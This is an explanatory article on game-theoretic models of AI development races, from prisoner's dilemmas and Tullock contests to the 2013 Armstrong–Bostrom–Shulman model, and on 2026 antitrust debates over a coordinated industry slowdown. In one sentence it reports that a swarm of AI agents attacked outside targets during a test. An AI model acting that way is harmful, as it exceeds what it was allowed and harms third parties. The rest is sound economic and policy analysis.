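# Game-theoretic models in which competition erodes AI safety investment

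## What a race model is and why competition law needs an answer about it

A race model is a formal game in which developers, the firms or laboratories competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, trade safety against the chance of being first. Developers that put less time and staff into testing their systems for dangerous behaviour can put more into speed. Economists use the models to work out how far rivalry pushes each developer towards speed, and whether all of them would do better under some restraint. The founding model dates from 2013 and builds on much older economic models of contests. In most race models, safety falls when there are more rivals, when the gap between them narrows or when the reward for finishing first grows, and a rule that binds every developer at once leaves people better off on average.

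Since September 2026, the subject has also been relevant to competition law (antitrust law in American usage). The heads of several leading AI companies have said that the industry should slow down together. Antitrust agencies are normally suspicious of agreements among rivals to slow down, and race models provide the main theoretical argument for allowing one.

### A game between two developers

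Game theorists describe a situation by its players, the strategies open to each player, and the payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Game theorists use equilibria to predict how self-interested players will end up, and the players may well dislike the outcome.

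An example with two developers is enough to show the mechanism. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for the real industry. Each developer decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or careless. The first to finish gets a prize of 100 and the other gets 0, which economists call a winner-take-all assumption. The winner then deploys its system. A careful winner avoids disaster 95% of the time and a careless one 70%, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If both developers make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. A careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time because it skips time-consuming precautions.

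If both are careful, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 95% of those cases, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one is careless, the careless one can expect 0.8 × 0.70 × 100 = 56, and its careful rival can expect 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. If both are careless, each can expect 0.5 × 0.70 × 100 = 35.

If its rival is careful, then, a developer gets 56 by being careless and 47.5 by being careful. If its rival is careless, it gets 35 by being careless and 19 by being careful. Carelessness is the best response either way (game theorists call such a strategy dominant), so in the only Nash equilibrium both developers are careless. Each gets 35, although each would have got 47.5 if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 30% instead of 5%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant strategy but both would do better if neither followed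 it. Promising each other to be careful would not solve the problem, because each developer would still gain 8.5 by breaking its promise if the other kept to it.

If a careless winner avoids disaster only 55% of the time and nothing else changes, a careless developer can expect 44 against a careful rival, which still gets 19. Two careless developers can expect 27.5 each.

| Choices | Payoffs when a careless winner avoids disaster 70% of the time | Payoffs when a careless winner avoids disaster 55% of the time |
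|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47.5 each | 47.5 each |
| One careless, one careful | 56 for the careless, 19 for the careful | 44 for the careless, 19 for the careful |
| Both careless | 35 each | 27.5 each |

A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (47.5 against 44), but it still does better by being careless if its rival is careless (27.5 against 19). Mutual care and mutual carelessness are therefore both Nash equilibria. This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful as long as it is confident enough that the other will be. Trust is enough to reach the better result, but in this example each developer must put the chance that its rival will be careful above about 71%.

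With the other figures fixed, the game depends on how often a careless winner avoids disaster. If that is more than about 59% of the time (but less often than a careful winner), the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 38% and 59% they face an assurance game, and below 38% taking care is the best choice whatever a rival does. So restraint gets easier as the danger grows, provided that the developers know how large the danger is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same ordering in a much richer model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously and disaster becomes more likely the further their systems get ahead of safety research. They compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and restraint. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only restraint is at high risk.

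A preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute sorts two-player races into four cases, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In the case labelled "Trust", which is close to the assurance game, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will not. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The example above has no such case because its two developers are identical.

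Much of the policy choice depends on which game the industry is playing. In an assurance game, developers need believable information about one another, which outside inspectors or open reporting might supply. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty for defecting, such as one imposed by an enforceable contract or a law.

### Harm to outsiders, and how antitrust law counts it

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose choice produces it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that turns careless while its rival stays careful gains 8.5 and the rival loses 28.5, but the developer considers only its own gain. The game leaves out people outside the industry. If they would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the same switch would raise their expected loss from 50 to 250, because the chance of disaster goes from 5% to 25%. The developer's gain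 would still be 8.5.

Expected welfare is the measure that includes those people. It is the sum of the benefits and harms to everyone, each weighted by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a likely gain.

Antitrust law uses a narrower measure, the consumer welfare standard, under which judges and agencies assess business conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, applied the standard to collaboration among competitors in a 2026 comment to the US agencies. It said that what matters is whether the collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude others or suppress innovation. On its face, a pact to delay better AI models restricts output and holds back innovation.

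US courts treat some agreements among rivals, above all price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposed that the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issue guidance promising rule-of-reason treatment for good-faith safety research. That would spare developers automatic condemnation, but it would leave open whether a lower chance of catastrophe is a competitive benefit or another kind of benefit that the test does not count.

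Judges also have reason to be wary because the prisoner's dilemma is the textbook model of a cartel. Two sellers would both earn more at a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. The law forbids them to agree on a price because their customers benefit when they fail to cooperate. The race model has the same structure, except that outsiders suffer when the developers fail to cooperate. Both developers prefer mutual care, by 47.5 to 35, but a court cannot decide from that preference alone whether to let them arrange it, because cartel members also prefer the high price. The case for an agreement has to rest on its effects on outsiders, whom the simplest games leave out.

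### The proposal to slow down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In the example above, that pressure is the drop from 35 to 19 that a developer faces if it alone becomes careful.

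In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom. He proposed pacing, which means developing capabilities no faster than safety advances. Two developments had persuaded him: AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. Under his plan, each company would first give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would finally seek terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei was more guarded about coordination among companies. He called some forms of it "legally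 challenging" and asked the government for what Huamani quotes as "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Amodei thinks that rivalry can also raise safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and other companies then copy it. In the game, this means that care attracts staff and customers and so helps a careful developer win. Cutting a careless developer's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to below about 68% would be enough to make care the best response to care, even at the original level of danger. Amodei offers his own experience of hiring as evidence, and he grants that the race to the bottom is "very real".

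The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the first essay on the day it appeared. Within a week, four paying AI subscribers had sued their companies and Anthropic in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani, they allege an illegal agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", which makes their subscriptions worth less. They object to developers who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask Congress for rules or an exemption. The plaintiffs hold that a competitive market produces responsible progress. This directly contradicts race models that take the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers left to decide individually are both careless.

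*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a pacing agreement raises significant issues under the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, because it can be characterised as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A second article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

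Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said publicly that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. In that account, the talks appear to have concerned cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown.

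Officials reacted coolly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Kanter's remark is an empirical claim about payoffs, and a race model with prisoner's dilemma payoffs contradicts it.

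The protections under discussion mostly concern information sharing. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cybersecurity threats, but Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Permission to share information could help developers in an assurance game, but it would not let them make the binding commitment they would need in a prisoner's dilemma.

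President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation, asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that could bankrupt them. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a co-author of a recent race model, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common constraints because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Critics give a less flattering explanation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that the proposals would entrench large incumbents. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, so we cannot tell from the chief executives' requests which is right.

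Competing AI firms might agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities because they believe safety requires it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised the practical question of whether antitrust law should treat such an agreement as ordinary cooperation on safety or as conduct that requires special protection.

By the end of that month Amodei was calling for legislation. His second essay proposes, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, and he argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on 2 December. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups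 cannot. A law that set the same pace for every developer would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers would not need to agree on a pace among themselves. Congress had passed no such law in the eleven weeks since the first essay, and the accord that the companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

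## Patent races, Tullock contests and the waste of competing for a prize

Economists studied whether rivals compete too hard for a prize long before anyone applied the question to AI. They began with businesses lobbying for monopoly licences and laboratories racing for patents, where too much competition wasted money. Models of AI races use much of the same mathematics, but in them competition also creates danger.

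### Spending to win a prize

Suppose several businesses lobby for a single licence, and the losers cannot recover what they spent. Economists call this rent seeking. The licence brings its holder a rent, meaning income beyond what the holder needs to stay in business, and the lobbying adds nothing to what the economy produces.

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980, and *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* states it for any number of players, n. The prize is worth V. Player i spends xᵢ, and its chance of winning is

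xᵢʳ / Σxⱼʳ

In a Tullock contest, player i's chance of winning is its spending xᵢ raised to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the players. Economists call this kind of formula, which turns effort into a chance of winning, a "contest success function". If nobody spends anything, all the players have an equal chance. A player's payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, V, minus its spending xᵢ. The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. A player that spends twice as much as its only rival has odds of 2 to 1 if r is 1, 4 to 1 if r is 2, and about 1.4 to 1 if r is one half.

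In equilibrium, the last unit that each player spends must bring in exactly one unit of expected prize. If it brought in more, the player would spend more. When all n players spend the same amount x, one extra unit from any of them raises its chance of winning by r(n−1)/(n²x). Setting that increase times V equal to 1 gives

x = r(n−1)V/n²

Together the players spend n times as much, which is a share r(n−1)/n of the prize. This loss is known as rent dissipation.

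With r = 1 and a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25. A player that raised its spending to 30 would win more often but could expect only 24.5, and one that cut it to 20 could expect 24.4. If both cut their spending to 5, their chances would stay even and each could expect 45. Competition therefore uses up half the prize without changing anyone's chance of winning it. With more players, each spends less but the total rises. Three players spend about 22 each and use up 67% of the prize, while five spend 16 each and use up 80%.

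The formula gives an equilibrium only if r is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. Above that limit, the players' combined spending under the formula would exceed the value of the prize. Each player's expected payoff, V/n − r(n−1)V/n², would be negative, so any one of them would do better to spend nothing.

Early writers disagreed about what would happen instead. A postulate named after the judge and scholar Richard Posner holds that total spending equals the value of the prize, while Tullock's formula seemed to allow spending to exceed it. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that above the limit there is an equilibrium in which players choose their spending at random. They also showed that total spending does not exceed the prize on average in any Nash equilibrium, though it can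 on a particular occasion. If r is infinite, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Two bidders for a prize of 100 then each pick a bid at random between 0 and 100. Their bids add up to 100 on average, and the total exceeds the prize about half the time.

New players can also enter. According to *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, the idea that entry continues until nobody expects a profit makes sense only if r is between 1 and 2. When r is 1 or less, players expect some profit however many there are. When r is 1.5, the third entrant brings expected profit to zero.

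All these results measure spending against the value players place on winning. Dickson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* that an observer usually knows only the prize's monetary value. Contestants who value winning at much more than that will appear to overspend even when they are following the equilibrium.

### Racing for a patent

Lobbying only decides who gets the licence, whereas research also produces an invention, and more spending can produce it sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, therefore modelled competition for a patent as a race in which finishing times are random and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm makes a single payment at the start, which buys it a discovery rate, the chance per month that it will finish given that it has not finished yet. A firm with a rate of 5% a month takes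 20 months on average, but it may finish earlier or later.

A firm's chance of finishing first is its discovery rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. This ratio is a contest success function, and if firms care little about when they receive the prize, Loury's race can reduce to Tullock's contest. Suppose a firm's discovery rate rises with the square root of its spending, so that r = 0.5. For a prize of 100, two firms spend 12.5 each and three spend about 11.1 each, but adding the third firm shortens the average wait for the first discovery by about 29%. Loury proved that, in general, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, although the first discovery still comes sooner.

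In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) assume that firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then keep paying for research until one of them makes the discovery. Adding the continuing payments reverses the result for individual firms, so that an extra rival makes each firm spend at a higher rate. With the same square-root relation, and again ignoring the date of the prize, each firm's monthly spending is 44% higher with three firms than with two.

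In both versions, a firm that finishes gains the prize but gives up whatever it could still expect from continuing the race. A new rival reduces that expectation, so finishing now becomes worth more and the firm has a stronger reason to hurry. In Loury's version, a second effect outweighs this one. The firm pays for its speed at the start and cannot get the money back, and a new rival will probably end the race earlier, which leaves that speed less time to produce a win. In Lee and Wilde's version, the firm pays monthly, so an earlier end also saves it some payments. This saving offsets the second effect and leaves only the stronger reason to hurry.

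AI developers have costs of both kinds. A developer that builds its own data centre commits much of the money in advance, whereas one that rents computing power can stop paying when the race is over. We therefore can't tell in general from the patent models whether another rival makes each developer invest more in speed, although in all of them the first to finish does so sooner.

Two of Loury's conclusions still hold after Lee and Wilde's change. For a given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society, because it counts the increase in its own chance of winning but ignores the decrease in its rivals' chances. Too many firms also enter if research must reach a certain scale to become efficient. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past what is best for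 society. They also found that a market may produce research that is too fast and takes too little risk, where risk means uncertainty about whether research will succeed, not danger to the public.

### Close races and laggards who give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that models such as Loury's do not describe races, because a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery and so no firm can ever be ahead. In their own first model, the chance of discovery rises with experience. Two firms work at the same fixed pace, and the patent is valuable enough to support only one of them.

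In that model even a tiny head start decides the race. If both firms kept going, the one that started first would be the first to reach the point where continuing was worthwhile even against a rival. It would then stay, and the other would have to leave at a loss. The follower can foresee this and has no way to take the lead, so it drops out at the start, even though discovery is random and it might have won by luck.

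Competition returns if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake, the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways for this to happen. Research may have stages, and a firm with less experience can complete the first by luck and become the favourite. Or firms may see their rivals' progress only after a delay, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader can respond.

The model represents the delay with a race of a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at one step per period. When the firms are level and near the end, both take two steps per period.

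If the leader is one step ahead, both firms should randomize their speed. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15, and the leader is one step from the finish and the follower two. If the leader always took one step, the follower would sprint by taking two, tie and win half the prize on average. If the follower always sprinted, the leader would sprint too and win outright. In equilibrium the leader sprints 70% of the time, and the follower gives up 80% of the time. Doubling the prize raises the leader's chance of sprinting to 85%.

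A larger prize has no effect in this model when one firm leads by two steps or more. When the firms are level, it makes them compete intensely over a longer part of the race, and Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that this extra competition lowers welfare unless the gain from earlier discovery covers its cost. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, the smallest lead again becomes enough to drive the follower out.

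Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner of a two-player race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When the rival does affect the winner's behavior, it does so only in the first stage. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), which models uncertain progress, they found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

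Laggards do not always give up, however. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey by Gilbert (2006), describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower may invest more than the leader. The leader can rely on the knowledge it has already built up, while the follower works harder to close the gap. If each addition to knowledge helps less than the one before, the follower always invests more. Gilbert thinks that economists have many models of research competition, with clear but differing predictions, and that the task is to find out which one fits a given market.

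These results imply that the number of rivals alone does not determine how much pressure a developer faces. Gilbert notes that new competitors do not affect the leader's pace if they start far enough behind and cannot catch up. Ten rivals far behind may therefore put less pressure on a developer than one rival a month behind. This depends on how uncertain research is and whether a late starter can jump ahead.

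### When racing is wasteful

A race can be wasteful because the reward for finishing first may far exceed the benefit to society of finishing sooner. Suppose that a patent is worth $500 million to its owner, that the invention brings society $10 million a month, and that a rival would have found it two months later. The winner gets the whole $500 million, but society gains only $20 million from having the invention two months sooner. Each firm has a reason to spend far more than $20 million to finish first.

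A race for a prize can also make up for some of the research that firms would otherwise neglect. Gilbert cites evidence that the return on research to society exceeds the return to the firm that pays for it, and an inventor that keeps only part of the value of its work has too little reason to do it. Competition can also counter a monopolist's reluctance to innovate. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist with a profitable old technology gains only the difference between its old and new profits when it innovates, whereas a firm in a competitive market has little old profit to lose.

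*Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, by Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert, covers technology for natural resources and includes both errors. A monopoly invents too slowly, while competition for patents makes progress too fast if the size of the resource stock meets a certain condition. Loury assumes that the winner's prize equals the benefit to society, so his finding of overinvestment cannot by itself show that a real industry does too much research. An economist would also need to estimate how much of an invention's value goes to people other than the inventor.

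### From waste to danger

So far, the cost of racing has been money, but a small model can show how racing also creates danger. The model is invented here for illustration, although the 2013 AI race model uses a similar trade-off.

Each of n developers divides its budget between speed and safety, and puts a share x into speed. Developer i finishes first with probability xᵢ/Σxⱼ, which is Tullock's formula with r = 1. If it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − xᵢ. A disaster destroys the prize. The developer's payoff is therefore

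V × (xᵢ/Σxⱼ) × (1 − xᵢ)

The budget is fixed, so a developer does not save any money by being slower. If a is the sum of its rivals' speed shares, its best choice satisfies xᵢ² + 2axᵢ = a. When all the developers choose the same share, a equals (n−1)x, and the solution is

x = (n−1)/(2n−1)

Two developers each put a third of their budgets into speed, so the chance of disaster is 33%. With a prize of 100, each can expect 0.5 × 0.67 × 100, or about 33. If one cut its speed share to 20%, its expected payoff would fall to 30 because it would win less often. Raising the share to 50% would also reduce the payoff to 30, because disaster would be more likely.

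| Number of competitors | Share of the prize spent in a Tullock contest with r = 1 | Chance of disaster in the speed-share model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 80% | 44% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 50% |

The danger levels off at 50% because even a developer with many rivals gains nothing from winning if a disaster destroys the prize. With so many rivals, its own choice hardly changes the total Σxⱼ, so it maximises x(1 − x) by choosing x = 1/2.

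A common rule for all the developers would push x towards zero. If two developers each put 1% of their budgets into speed, they would have equal chances of winning, the chance of disaster would be 1%, and each would have an expected payoff of 49.5. But the rule would need enforcement, because the safer the other developers are, the less speed a cheat needs to overtake them. If one developer secretly raised its share to about 9%, it would win 90% of the time and its expected payoff would rise to about 82, while its rival's would drop to about 10.

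This payoff has the same form as the one in Lee and Wilde's race, provided that their fixed cost is zero, that discovery rates rise with the square root of spending, and that the date of the prize does not matter. The expected loss from disaster replaces the expected running costs. That is why more rivals push each developer to go faster here, as in Lee and Wilde's race, rather than to hold back, as in Loury's.

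Firms bear most of the loss when they waste money in a patent race, but an AI disaster also harms outsiders, and the payoff above leaves out that harm. A developer liable for it would choose a lower x.

In recent race models, the race itself creates the danger. Development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so firms do not waste money by racing. Unlike in the patent-race models, however, research adds a hazard that all the firms share, which is a chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also builds on the patent-race papers. In Gan's model, each developer improves its chance of the prize by speeding up but bears only part of the hazard it adds. In the illustration, by contrast, a careless loser harms nobody because only the winner's choice matters.

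In the illustration, people also gain nothing from having the technology sooner, so a rule that almost halts development does them no harm. That assumption favours the rule, and the patent models show why it matters. If AI brought medical treatments or cheaper goods forward by several years, some of the speed that competition produces would be worth having.

As a simple extension, suppose that a safely completed system is worth 1 to society when developers put nothing into speed and 1 + s when they put in everything, rising steadily in between. If a disaster destroys that value but does no other harm, expected welfare at speed share x is (1 − x)(1 + sx). The best speed share is still zero if s is 1 or less. If s is 3, so that full speed would make the system worth four times as much, the best share is a third, which is what two developers choose without any rule. If s is above 3, two developers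 go too slowly. The value of s at which developers choose the best share without a rule is 5 for three developers and 9 for five.

These thresholds rise steeply if a disaster also harms outsiders. If the harm to everyone else is 10, which is ten times the value of a system completed without any effort on speed, two developers go too fast unless s is at least 33.

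## The 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, step by step

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the founding race model and asked what makes a race to build powerful AI more or less dangerous. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, released the paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published the article version in 2016. Later researchers have extended and criticised the model. The model is short enough to work through in full.

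### Scores, safety and payoffs

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always builds its AI first.

The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's success is 40%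 as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Going from no precautions to complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, whatever the value of µ. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If µ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than one point about 81% of the time, so taking fewer precautions seldom changes who wins.

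The teams choose their safety levels at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### Three cases of what teams know

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI organisations at the time were close to this situation, because they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

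Since all the teams know the same things, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now beats its best rival in races that it would have lost by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. The team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

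se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding a rival doesn't change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it reduces what the team loses, because the team wins less often.

In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. The simplest version has two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1. If the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, its score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a team with capability x and safety s wins with probability x − s. A team with e = 1 gets nothing when it loses, so its expected payoff is s(x − s). This is highest when s = x/2, so the best response to a rival that sets its safety at half its capability is to do the same. For example, a team with a capability of 1 has an expected payoff of 0.25 if it sets its safety at 0.5, and 0.24 if it chooses 0.4 or 0.6.

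For any number of teams, a team with capability x is the most capable with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε in a team's safety raises its chance of winning by ε(n−1)xⁿ⁻²/((1−s′)µⁿ⁻¹). Multiplying this by se gives the gain, and the loss is ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the two equal and cancelling gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is a straight line:

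s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

Teams again choose complete safety if the formula gives a value above 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they are more likely to win, and so more likely to suffer from their own risk-taking.

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap between the best two matters. Call this gap ∆ (delta) and the leader's safety s. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − ∆, and it can then expect a payoff of about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can be as careful as it likes until overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when the two payoffs are equal:

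s − ∆ = s(1 − e), so s = ∆/e

Complete safety is again the upper limit. For example, if the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win only by choosing a level below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff below 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try to win.

### How likely a disaster is

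Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall probability of disaster by averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster when µ is low | Probability of disaster when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ is below en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n+1)k), if µ is below k | kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
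| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), if µ is below e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

The formulas for low µ follow from the safety levels. With private information, the most capable of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n+1), and dividing this by k gives its average safety. With public information, the average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n+1), and dividing this by e gives the leader's average safety. The formulas for high µ differ because some or all of the teams reach complete safety, the maximum.

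The next table shows the results for µ = 2 and e = 1. With these values, the range of capability is twice what a team gives up to be completely safe, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. With public information, this happens because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams on their own, with an average gap of 0.33 instead of 0.67.

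In all three equilibria, the most capable team wins, as it would if every team were completely safe. The teams therefore create danger without changing who wins, just as equally matched players in a Tullock contest spend money without changing their chances. Bova and colleagues give a formula in which each team's expected payoff, before it learns its capability, is proportional to expected safety. In the race above, five teams without information each have an expected payoff of 0.08. A rule that made all of them completely safe would raise this to 0.2. As in the speed-share model, the rule has no downside because nobody gains from getting AI sooner.

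Armstrong and colleagues did not work out such a rule in detail, but they suggested that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous. They also recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Mergers of leading developers would attract attention from competition agencies.

### When more teams make the race safer

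Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams generally raises the risk, but lowers it when capability is private and µ is high enough. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Their explanation is that only weak teams take risks when capability is private, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With more teams, the winner is indeed less likely to fall below any fixed level of capability, but extra rivals also lead stronger teams to take risks. With two teams, those with a capability below 1.5 take some risk, and with five, those below 3 do, so the chance that the winner is a risk-taker rises from 14% to 24%. The overall risk still falls because the best of five risk-takers is usually near the top of this range, where teams skimp only a little on safety. When the winner is a risk-taker, the chance of disaster averages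 33% with two teams and 17% with five. Multiplying these figures by 14% and 24% gives the overall risks of 4.7% and 4.0%.

The exception applies only to races that are already fairly safe. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two when µ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. At an enmity of 1, this happens when µ exceeds about 7.3, where the risk is about 2.5%.

### Why knowledge raises the danger

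The model's best-known result is that information can be harmful. When teams know nothing, the risk is never higher than in the other two cases. Which of those two is riskier depends on µ and e. The table below uses two teams and an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1.67 | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
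| 8 | 0% | 1.2% | 6.1% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to consider that it might win and bear whatever risk it took. A team that knows it is weak can expect to lose, so it loses little by skimping on safety. Stronger teams respond by skimping too. They also use part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together, so a small cut in precautions is more likely to change who wins. At µ = 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1, but scores range only from 0 to 0.33. Even the strongest team then chooses a safety level of 0.67, although it would have been completely safe if it had not known its capability.

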